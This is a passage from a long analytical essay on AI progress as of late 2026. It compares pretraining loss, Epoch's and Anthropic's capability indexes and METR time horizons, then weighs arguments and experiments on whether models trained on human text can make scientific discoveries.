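| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Kaplan credits the difference to large-scale reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved without a lower loss, scoring 130, 132.9 and 140.5 with the same loss of 0.279. Pretraining still matters a lot. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by another 27 points and the loss fell by 0.141. But a forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have missed most of the progress in 2024 and 2025.

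Anthropic's loss has also fallen, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. An unreleased internal model reached 0.225 in November. The test data differ, so these levels can't be compared with OpenAI's, but the slopes can. Until April 2026 the loss fell by about 0.02 a year. From April to November it fell at about 0.04 a year if the internal model is included, and at about the old rate if only public models are. This acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's and depends on including the internal model.

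Capability indexes show no bend in 2026 to match OpenAI's. METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. This skill raises test scores but is not measured by pretraining loss, so slow progress in pretraining and fast improvement in reasoning could produce the same rise in scores as fast progress in pretraining and slow improvement in reasoning. This is a hypothesis, and METR labels such notes as less carefully reviewed than its reports.

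### How the two capability scales work

An individual test is useful only briefly, because models go from failing nearly every question to passing nearly all of them, often within a year or two, and scores on the next test aren't comparable. ECI combines many tests into one scale, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty b and a slope a, and predicts the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). It uses the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model doesn't have to take every test, because the tests that several models share make it possible to place them all on the same scale.

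Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 tests in Epoch's index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's version (AECI) draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private tests, and its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the AECI, and the internal model of November 2026 scores 186.3. GPT-6.2 Astra is three points behind Fable on the AECI, but Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Fable and Astra are level on the ECI, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*.

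METR's time horizon measures AI capability in hours of human work instead of an abstract score. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR put together three sets of tasks, ranging from 66 one-step jobs that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds to research problems that take experts eight hours. METR established how long each task takes people, ran the models on all the tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate against task length. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

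*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 runs from five hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few harder ones to establish an upper limit. The doubling time is less uncertain than the horizon itself, at 5.6 months if the horizon is five hours and 3.5 months if it is 66. At 80% success, the longest published horizon from early 2026 is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

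*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended METR's set of tasks to include much longer jobs and some that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on work that a program can check, and that the models did worse on other work. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

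### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one AI model and repeated the test.

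Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines fitted these three best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The second line starts with a jump and then climbs two to three times as fast as the first. Several upward-bending curves fitted nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact shape of the growth.

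WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and companies haven't trained models for those conditions. Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. But the pattern is consistent with progress speeding up where companies could apply reinforcement learning. All three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a verifier is easy to build.

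It is unclear whether the faster pace will last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an analysis written around the time of GPT-5, suggests that companies were quickly raising the scale of reinforcement learning from almost nothing to that of pretraining. They could do that only once. If the extra speed stopped there, the whole episode would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The trend hadn't slowed by late 2026, which counts against the strongest version of this idea, but by then companies were also spending far more and AI was doing more of the research.

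### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, argues that all these charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites data that OpenAI and Google released about AI agents doing real research tasks in-house. At OpenAI the agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after Naam adjusted the figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google the task length was about nine minutes.

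Extrapolating METR's benchmark through ECI gives horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. He attributes the gap to the selection of tasks. A benchmark needs problems that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and much ordinary work isn't so clear-cut.

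Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time. It counts how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this and replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. But if the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, or about two doublings.

The best reply is OpenAI's own data on longer tasks. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Their success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October was higher than their rate in March on tasks half as long.

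A rough calculation shows how this fits with Naam's finding. Assume, as METR does, that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length, and place each group of tasks at the middle of its range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

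Two data points per month are weak evidence, and researchers may have given the agents different tasks in October than in March. Still, the same data show slow growth at 80% and a doubling about every five months at 50%. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

That makes sense if many failures have little to do with length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If a fifth of all tasks fail for reasons that have little to do with length, no task is short enough for 80% success. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean anyone can hand over a day's work and leave it unsupervised. His data are weaker evidence that progress as a whole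 is slow, because they show how fast one threshold moves, and an agent that succeeds half the time can still be quite useful if its work is quick to check.

### What the choice of scale decides

Suppose a model and its successors gain ability at a steady one unit a year, relative to a single test with a slope of 1. The ECI formula then gives three descriptions of this progress.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Questions answered correctly | Odds of a correct answer |
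|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

The same progress is linear when measured by ability score, levels off when measured by the percentage of correct answers, and is exponential when measured by the odds of a correct answer. None of these is the true shape, since the ability score is the logarithm of the odds.

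The same relation connects the two main measures of progress, ECI and the time horizon. Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then mean four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long. By this rule, a steady rise in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

People can understand hours without a statistical model, but an eight-hour task isn't eight times as hard as a one-hour task in any sense that everyone would accept. It may be the same kind of work for longer, or it may need a plan that the shorter task didn't.

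A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than the shape of a curve does. Smoothly stretching or squeezing a scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. The jump and steeper line that Epoch found when reasoning models arrived would therefore show up whether capability is measured in hours, points or odds. The claim that capability grows exponentially is true of METR's horizon but false of ECI, so it means almost nothing unless the scale is named.

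### If computing power slows down

Most forecasts extend these trends, which developed while computing power was expanding rapidly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen without that expansion. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and the research that improves algorithms also needs computing power. Since both the horizon and computing power grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power.

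If computing power then grew at half its former exponential rate, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, so it would take 8.6 years instead of 4.3. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, Whitfill and colleagues found that a one-month horizon at 80% success could arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies.

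They assume in their model that AI won't speed up research on algorithms enough to make up for scarce chips, but McCandlish expects that it will. Kaplan's disclosure does not clearly support him, because although Anthropic kept improving its models with fairly small training runs, it used large numbers of computers to find the improvements that made those runs small. To test which account is right, somebody would have to see whether a leading laboratory could keep up its pace with a fixed stock of chips, and every leading laboratory has kept adding them.

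## Why learning from human data might limit new ideas

Sceptics question whether a model can come up with new ideas by learning to predict what people have written. They give several reasons, some of which have held up much better than others since 2024.

### Obedient students

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf writes that he did well at school because he could predict the exam questions, then found that he was an average researcher who struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are building the same kind of student. Their hardest tests contain questions with known answers, whereas Copernicus went against everything in what Wolf calls his training dataset when he proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun. Wolf says models instead do "manifold filling", which means filling the gaps between things people already know. In Fortune (2025), he also argued that in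 discovery and art, people usually want the most interesting result rather than the most likely one.

In his essay, he also expected AI to write a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but said this wouldn't count because somebody else had posed the question. Matching Einstein's achievement in Go would mean inventing the game. In mathematics, it might mean connecting unrelated fields in a way that opens a new area of research. The AI proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute his main claim, but they do make a smaller one out of date, that models hadn't produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. Several of the proofs that Xie examined did roughly that by borrowing a theorem from another field.

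One of Wolf's examples, CRISPR, looks more like those proofs than like Copernicus's idea. Biologists knew CRISPR as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. If applying a known tool in a new field counts as a paradigm shift, models can already do something similar, at least in mathematics. Copernicus is harder for them to match, because his idea contradicted what nearly everyone had written. Wolf doesn't claim that models will never have such ideas. He blames what companies reward, and wants them to train models to question their own knowledge and test whether they do.

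### Models as a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that people are wrong to class them with minds. A market price compresses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model similarly compresses a huge body of text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote. People and animals can act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies organise and pass on what those people and animals come up with, and Farrell and colleagues don't think making models larger will change this.

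They argue that because training makes a model reproduce the probabilities of text on average, it tends to be most accurate in situations that are common in its training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones.

The classification alone doesn't rule out new ideas. A price can carry information that no single trader has, and Farrell and colleagues accept that models may find patterns no individual person can see. They also see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't one day seek the truth as people do. Their description fitted most uses of AI when *Science* published it in March 2025, but it fits less well now that agents write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. This is a limited way of acting on the world and learning from the result.

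Jedlička concludes in *Quo Vadis?* (2026) that AI already participates significantly in discovery, and that in some projects people do little more than set the objective and supervise. Farrell and Shalizi keep to the older view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a system can find something new without being self-motivated.

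### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

The central example in *Theory Is All You Need*, by the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024), is an imaginary language model trained in 1633 on everything people had written by then. Almost all of that text put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would have dismissed Galileo's support for Copernicus's Sun-centred theory. It would have been more likely to endorse astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

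This is probably right about the model's default answer. But a language model's probabilities depend on the text in front of it. To predict the next sentence of Copernicus's book well, it has to represent his theory, however rare that theory is elsewhere. If the model sided with Galileo in one answer out of 1,000, then 1,000 separate answers would have a 63% chance of including at least one that did. But the model would have no way to pick out that answer, and more reading wouldn't give it one. It would need observations, or calculations that it could check.

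Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly. Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in 1903. The New York Times estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. According to Felin and Holweg, anyone who matched belief to evidence would have given up. The Wrights had a theory that broke flight down into lift, propulsion and steering, and they used it to choose which experiments to run. Felin and Holweg call a gap between belief and existing data a *data–belief asymmetry*, and they think new knowledge depends on it.

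The example is good evidence that a theory can guide experiments, but it doesn't show that a discoverer has to believe the theory. A person or a program can test an idea they think is unlikely to work. If a trial costs $1,000 and success would be worth $1 million, a 1% chance of success is reason enough to try. Also, many beliefs that looked delusional turned out to be wrong, and Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they deliberately picked one that turned out to be correct.

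They flatly claimed that a language model doesn't reason and can't solve new problems, but they based this on models from 2024 and earlier, and mathematical results from 2026 contradict it. They did acknowledge in a footnote that future systems might reproduce the reasoning they attribute only to people. Their argument about evidence still holds. The Wrights settled the question by producing new data, which no system can do by reading.

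### Abduction and general relativity

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, accepts much more of what AI can do. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind and helped build AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system. He follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in dividing reasoning into three kinds. *Deduction* applies a rule to a case: rain wets the grass and it rained, so the grass is wet. *Induction* infers the rule from many cases: the grass has been wet after every rainfall, so rain wets the grass. *Abduction* proposes an explanation for something surprising: the grass is wet, so perhaps it rained. In science, the explanation may have to be a rule that nobody has thought of. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but that their structure prevents them from making this kind of abductive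 jump.

Zahavy's test case is general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Newton's theory was already extremely accurate. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that gravity acts on equals the mass that resists acceleration, which is why all objects fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A program that revises theories to reduce their prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce. Deduction wouldn't have helped either, because it needs axioms and physics lacked the right ones. Einstein found the decisive one by imagining that a man falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy thinks this step took physical intuition, and that an AI would therefore need a simulated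 world it can act in.

This is a convincing argument against the idea that discovery is only data-fitting, but Zahavy's concessions narrow his case to the choice of axioms. He agrees that a model could plausibly spot that Maxwell's constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time. Such a contradiction is also an error signal, although it isn't in the data. He also agrees that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915 could probably derive general relativity, and could find the kind of mistake that delayed Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann by two years.

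Zahavy reports no experiment in which models fail to make that choice. His evidence that the choice requires physical simulation is mostly Einstein's own account of how he thought, and people can be wrong about where their ideas came from. He cites the ARC puzzles as a test of the logical part of abduction, because solvers must infer a hidden rule from two to five examples. Jedlička reports substantial improvement on these puzzles, though people still do better on some. Zahavy also limits his proposed remedy to the physical sciences, since mathematics has no physical objects to simulate.

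*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. It gave an open model with 20 billion weights pairs of rival explanations and asked which one in each pair reinterpreted the underlying concept. Some trials used the real names of the quantities, and others replaced every name. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Episode | Correct with real names | Correct with names replaced |
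|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether theory | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

Relativity's score held up after the names were replaced because its algebra is recognisable without them. Real names also raised the score on the invented episodes, which had no history to remember, so the other rows don't simply show that the model remembered the history of science and couldn't recognise a reinterpretation for itself. Replacing the names probably also removed the meaning of the quantities, which a human scientist would need too. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a good account of Einstein's reasoning as proof of an ability to repeat it. The test covered only five episodes and one fairly small model, which had to choose between ideas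 rather than invent one.

### A ceiling set by the training data

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) state the inheritance argument mathematically in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They build on a 2024 result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about *hallucinations*, the false statements that models produce.

A *monofact* is a statement that appears exactly once in the training data. If 1,000 documents contain one statement each, and 200 of those statements are monofacts, the monofact rate, μ, is 0.2. This rate estimates the *missing mass*, the chance that the next document from the same source will contain a statement that hasn't appeared before. The estimate works because a document removed at random from the 1,000 has a 20% chance of containing a statement that the other 999 don't. I. J. Good, who later proposed the intelligence explosion,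 published this estimate in 1953.

A model is *calibrated* if the probability it gives to a group of statements matches how often such statements really occur. A calibrated model in this example has to devote about 20% of its output to statements it hasn't seen. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents contain only truths, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Nearly all the unseen output is then false, which gives a lower bound:

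hallucination rate ≥ μ − CE − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)

CE is the calibration error, N is the number of documents, and a larger m means that truths are rarer among all possible statements. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For a million documents and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.005, and the term before it is negligible when truths are rare enough. So a well-calibrated model with a monofact rate of 0.2 hallucinates in at least roughly a fifth of its output. The bound applies to arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from a rule, such as a book's publication date.

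Under the same assumptions, a model can't discover anything, because no unseen statement is more promising than another. Science doesn't fit those assumptions, since chemists can tell that some untried compounds are much more likely to exist than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide all possible statements into those the model has observed, a *frontier* of plausible candidates, and a vast number of others, almost all of them false. Given the training data, each frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true.

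Let γ be the average probability that a frontier statement produced by a model is true, counting each statement as often as the model produces it. The expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations is then γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.5, 1,000 frontier statements contain about 500 discoveries and 500 hallucinations. If γ is 0.1, they contain about 100 discoveries and 900 hallucinations. A model can improve the ratio by keeping to statements that are more likely to be true, but the discoveries among these are also the least surprising.

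The theory then limits how much of a model's whole output can consist of discoveries:

expected discovery rate ≤ β(μ + CE + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N))

The bound includes the factor β because at most that share of the frontier output is true. The terms in brackets limit the amount of frontier output. A calibrated model assigns the frontier no more probability than the missing mass, and μ estimates the missing mass with a sampling error that shrinks as N grows. The proof also requires that the groups used to measure calibration don't mix frontier statements with observed ones. With β = 0.5, μ = 0.2, CE = 0.05 and a very large N, at most 12.5% of the output can be discoveries. Doubling μ, the monofact rate, to 0.4 raises this limit to 22.5%.

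There is also a floor of α(1 − ρ)(μ − CE), minus the same small corrections as in Kalai and Vempala's bound, where ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the floor in the example is 0.75%, about one-seventeenth of the ceiling. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so the formulas don't yet predict how much any real model will discover.

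They do explain why discovery and hallucination tend to rise together. Both consist of statements that weren't in the training data. When the training data contains more monofacts, a calibrated model produces more of these statements, and some of them will be false unless γ is 1.

The ceiling is weaker than it looks because it applies to imitation. Calibration error raises the ceiling, so a model that doesn't try to match the frequencies in its data can discover more than a calibrated one could. Reinforcement learning can produce such a model. The ceiling also applies to unchecked output. If a proof checker can easily discard the 900 hallucinations, a model with γ = 0.1 is very useful. The theory also takes the list of possible statements as given, so it explains little about how a new concept would reach the frontier.

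### Experiments on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the prediction with two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some required properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and had to give the exact formula. The researchers trained it on the November 2024 version of a database and tested it on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. In the gene-regulation task, the model had to find the one edit to a stretch of 200 DNA letters that would change its regulatory activity by stated amounts in three cell types. The researchers tested it on examples randomly withheld from training.

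The researchers built training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0 to 1. For materials, a monofact was a combination of elements that occurred in only one example. For DNA, it was a sequence that shared no more than 150 letters with any other. Discovery rose with the monofact rate in both tasks and for both models, whether the models had one attempt or 16. With 16 attempts at each material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the targets at a monofact rate of 0, 22.5% at 0.5 and 27.8% at 1. Discovery also rose when every training set contained the same number of element combinations, so variety in the data doesn't fully explain the increase.

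The effect is consistent but modest, and a model trained without any monofacts still found a fifth of the targets. This doesn't violate the ceiling, because the monofact rate is based on individual statements in the theory but on combinations of elements in the experiment, so a rate of 0 in the experiment doesn't mean that nothing was missing. Because of this difference, the experiment tests the direction of the prediction but not the formula.

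On withheld materials from the same 2024 database, discoveries and hallucinations rose together, as the theory predicts, but on the 2025 materials they didn't. There, 98% to 99% of the model's output was already new at every monofact rate, and a higher rate turned some of the hallucinations into discoveries. The theory assumes that training and test data come from the same source, so it doesn't cover the 2025 case, which is the one that most resembles research.

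Repeated training weakened the effect. When gpt-oss-20b went through the second stage of training three or five times, its calibration error grew as the monofact rate rose, while discovery stayed roughly flat. The extra passes helped when monofacts were scarce, but a single pass worked best when they were common. Earlier studies found that repetition pushes models towards memorising, which probably explains these results. Repetition could therefore be a problem for companies that plan to train many times on a limited supply of human text.

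Scoring by exact recovery tests whether a model can reach one particular unseen answer. This undercounts success, because a different formula that meets all the requirements scores nothing. In other ways the task is easier than research, because somebody else had chosen the question and knew that an answer existed, and the model was given the crystal structure of the target material. Without the structure, the best result fell from 27.8% to 20.6%, and with only the list of elements it fell to 13.9%. The experiment measures known-method discovery, as described in the first section, and none of its targets required a new question or concept.

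### The "novelty horizon"

*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a language model cannot generate valid scientific data beyond a fixed boundary. A task lies beyond this "novelty horizon" if it requires the model to go outside the convex hull of its training data (the set of all weighted averages of known examples), or if it needs causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't contain or information from after training ended.

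Their evidence comes from one circuit. They asked a language model for measurements from a short circuit with diodes, first giving it basic details and then the full experimental procedure, and compared the results with real readings. Data from a script that the model wrote fit Ohm's law too closely. They deviated from it by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, the size of a computer's rounding error, while the real measurements deviated by about 0.006 ohms because instruments are noisy. When given the full procedure, the model produced data that covered the wrong range of voltages.

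This is a useful warning against letting a model make up data, but it is very weak evidence about discovery. No human or machine can know an instrument's readings without taking them, and a scientist with a new theory of circuits would still have to build a circuit to test it. The near-perfect agreement with Ohm's law shows that the script calculated one quantity from the others and left out realistic noise. This flaw in a simulation of one circuit doesn't establish a general rule about language models.

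The definition's first condition is also too broad. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any new point lies outside the convex hull of the examples, even when there are millions of them. The condition would place much ordinary work beyond the horizon, including work that models do well.

### Models trained only on old text

A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before the discovery of special relativity and see whether it arrives at the theory, as *The Industrialization of Research* proposed. Wolf suggested something similar in his essay. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with knowledge up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity.

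Suitable models now exist, but they are small. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion weights and was first trained on 22 billion word fragments of text from before 1900, about 1/1,600 of the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion weights whose knowledge stops in 1930, and proposes testing whether such models can come up with later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935 or Alan Turing's theory of computation of 1936. The Decoder reported that talkie's developers hoped to collect more than a trillion fragments, enough for a model comparable to GPT-3.5.

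A failure at that size would prove little, because OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics only at a pretraining loss far below GPT-3.5's. If physics requires the same level of ability, there may not be enough surviving pre-1911 text to reach it by pretraining alone.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge can leak into the training text through modern introductions, footnotes and wrongly dated scans. According to another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the project's standard base model includes some data from after 1900, while a separate version leaves it out. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A clean model should be worse at predicting descriptions of events after its cutoff, and should fail direct questions about them. Such checks can catch widespread leaks but could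 miss a single paragraph about relativity, which might be enough to spoil a test.

A subtler problem is that training exercises can contain hints. GPT-1900 was also trained with reinforcement learning on contradictions in physics. The people who write such exercises know which contradictions turned out to matter, and identifying those contradictions was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

### What human discoverers inherit

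The usual reply to the inheritance argument is that people also build new ideas from old ones, and Zahavy's own history of relativity supports this. Einstein took his doubts about privileged points of view from Ernst Mach and his model of a field theory from Maxwell. Grossmann brought him the mathematics of curved space, and Max von Laue had already worked out the quantity that describes matter and energy in the final equations. Similarly, the Wright brothers studied Lilienthal's notebooks.

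Even some of the best human experts cling to what they have learned, as Wolf expects an obedient model to do. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, continued to believe in the ether and assumed that something hid its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to cancel the expected signal.

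So inheriting ideas can't by itself rule out a breakthrough. But the reply explains less about the decisive step, which for Einstein was reinterpreting an existing idea without a new ingredient to combine with it. Henri Poincaré already had the formula for time in a moving frame, but called the result fictitious. Einstein used the same formula and said the result was simply time.

Even when a breakthrough only requires combining known ideas, someone has to choose which combinations to try. A field with 10,000 known ideas has about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion possible triples. A fast machine can work through many of them if it can check each one quickly, as it can in much of mathematics. When each check takes a year in a laboratory, the machine needs good judgment about which few to try, and it may have learned that judgment from experts who hold on to mistaken ideas, as some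 physicists did with the ether.

Science partly gets around this problem because scientists differ. When most physicists were patching the old theory, it was enough that Einstein didn't. We could lose that diversity if a few similar AI models do most of the intellectual work. Farrell and colleagues raise the concern that models will make culture more uniform, but think that debate among several models with different perspectives could make it more diverse.

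There is some evidence that AI models tend to produce similar ideas. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and less often to a weaver. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 language processing researchers to write and review research ideas. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts'. But when the model generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

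In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned AI or human ideas to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. Reviewers' ratings then fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, in both novelty and effectiveness, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared. The AI's ideas came from a 2024 model, and newer models may well do better. But the drop suggests that some of the ideas' apparent originality reflected a poor sense of what would work.

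## How AI systems learn beyond their human data

Poor judgment about which ideas will work matters less if a system can test them. The ceiling that Uzunoglu and colleagues derived applies to models that imitate their data without checking the results. AI systems can go beyond their human examples in several ways, the simplest of which requires no checking.

### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of online chess games. One model saw only games between players rated 1000 or lower, and two others had cut-offs of 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record without being told the rules or shown the board. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths. The models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both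 played at about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

They managed this only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the players would, which is like letting a randomly chosen player make each move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the result can't be better than the best player. Near 0, the model always plays the move it finds most probable, which amounts to a vote among the players.

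A majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual judges who cast it. Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. On average 60.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer judges are right. That is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

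Voting doesn't remove errors that the judges share. Suppose the same bad textbook has misled all 101 judges about 30% of the questions, and they are right 86% of the time on the rest. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority can't be right more than 70% of the time. When most judges are wrong, a vote makes things worse. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 2% of the time. Felin and Holweg's imaginary model of 1633 would be in this position, since nearly all its sources put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

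The chess model with the cut-off of 1500 didn't outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games weren't varied enough, and they found that moves in common positions varied less as the cut-off rose. On their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Three models are too few to prove this explanation, though it is consistent with the arithmetic of voting.

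A model can also combine the knowledge of experts in different fields. Suppose three experts each know every answer in their own field and guess among ten options elsewhere. On a question in the first expert's field, averaging their answers gives the right one a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 40%, and each wrong one about 7%. A model that always gives the most probable answer is then right in all three fields. It knows more than any one of the experts, but for each question, one of them already knew the answer. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

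### Searching with a checker

A system that can test its own guesses may find something nobody knew. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model writes programs and a separate program, the *evaluator*, runs and scores them.

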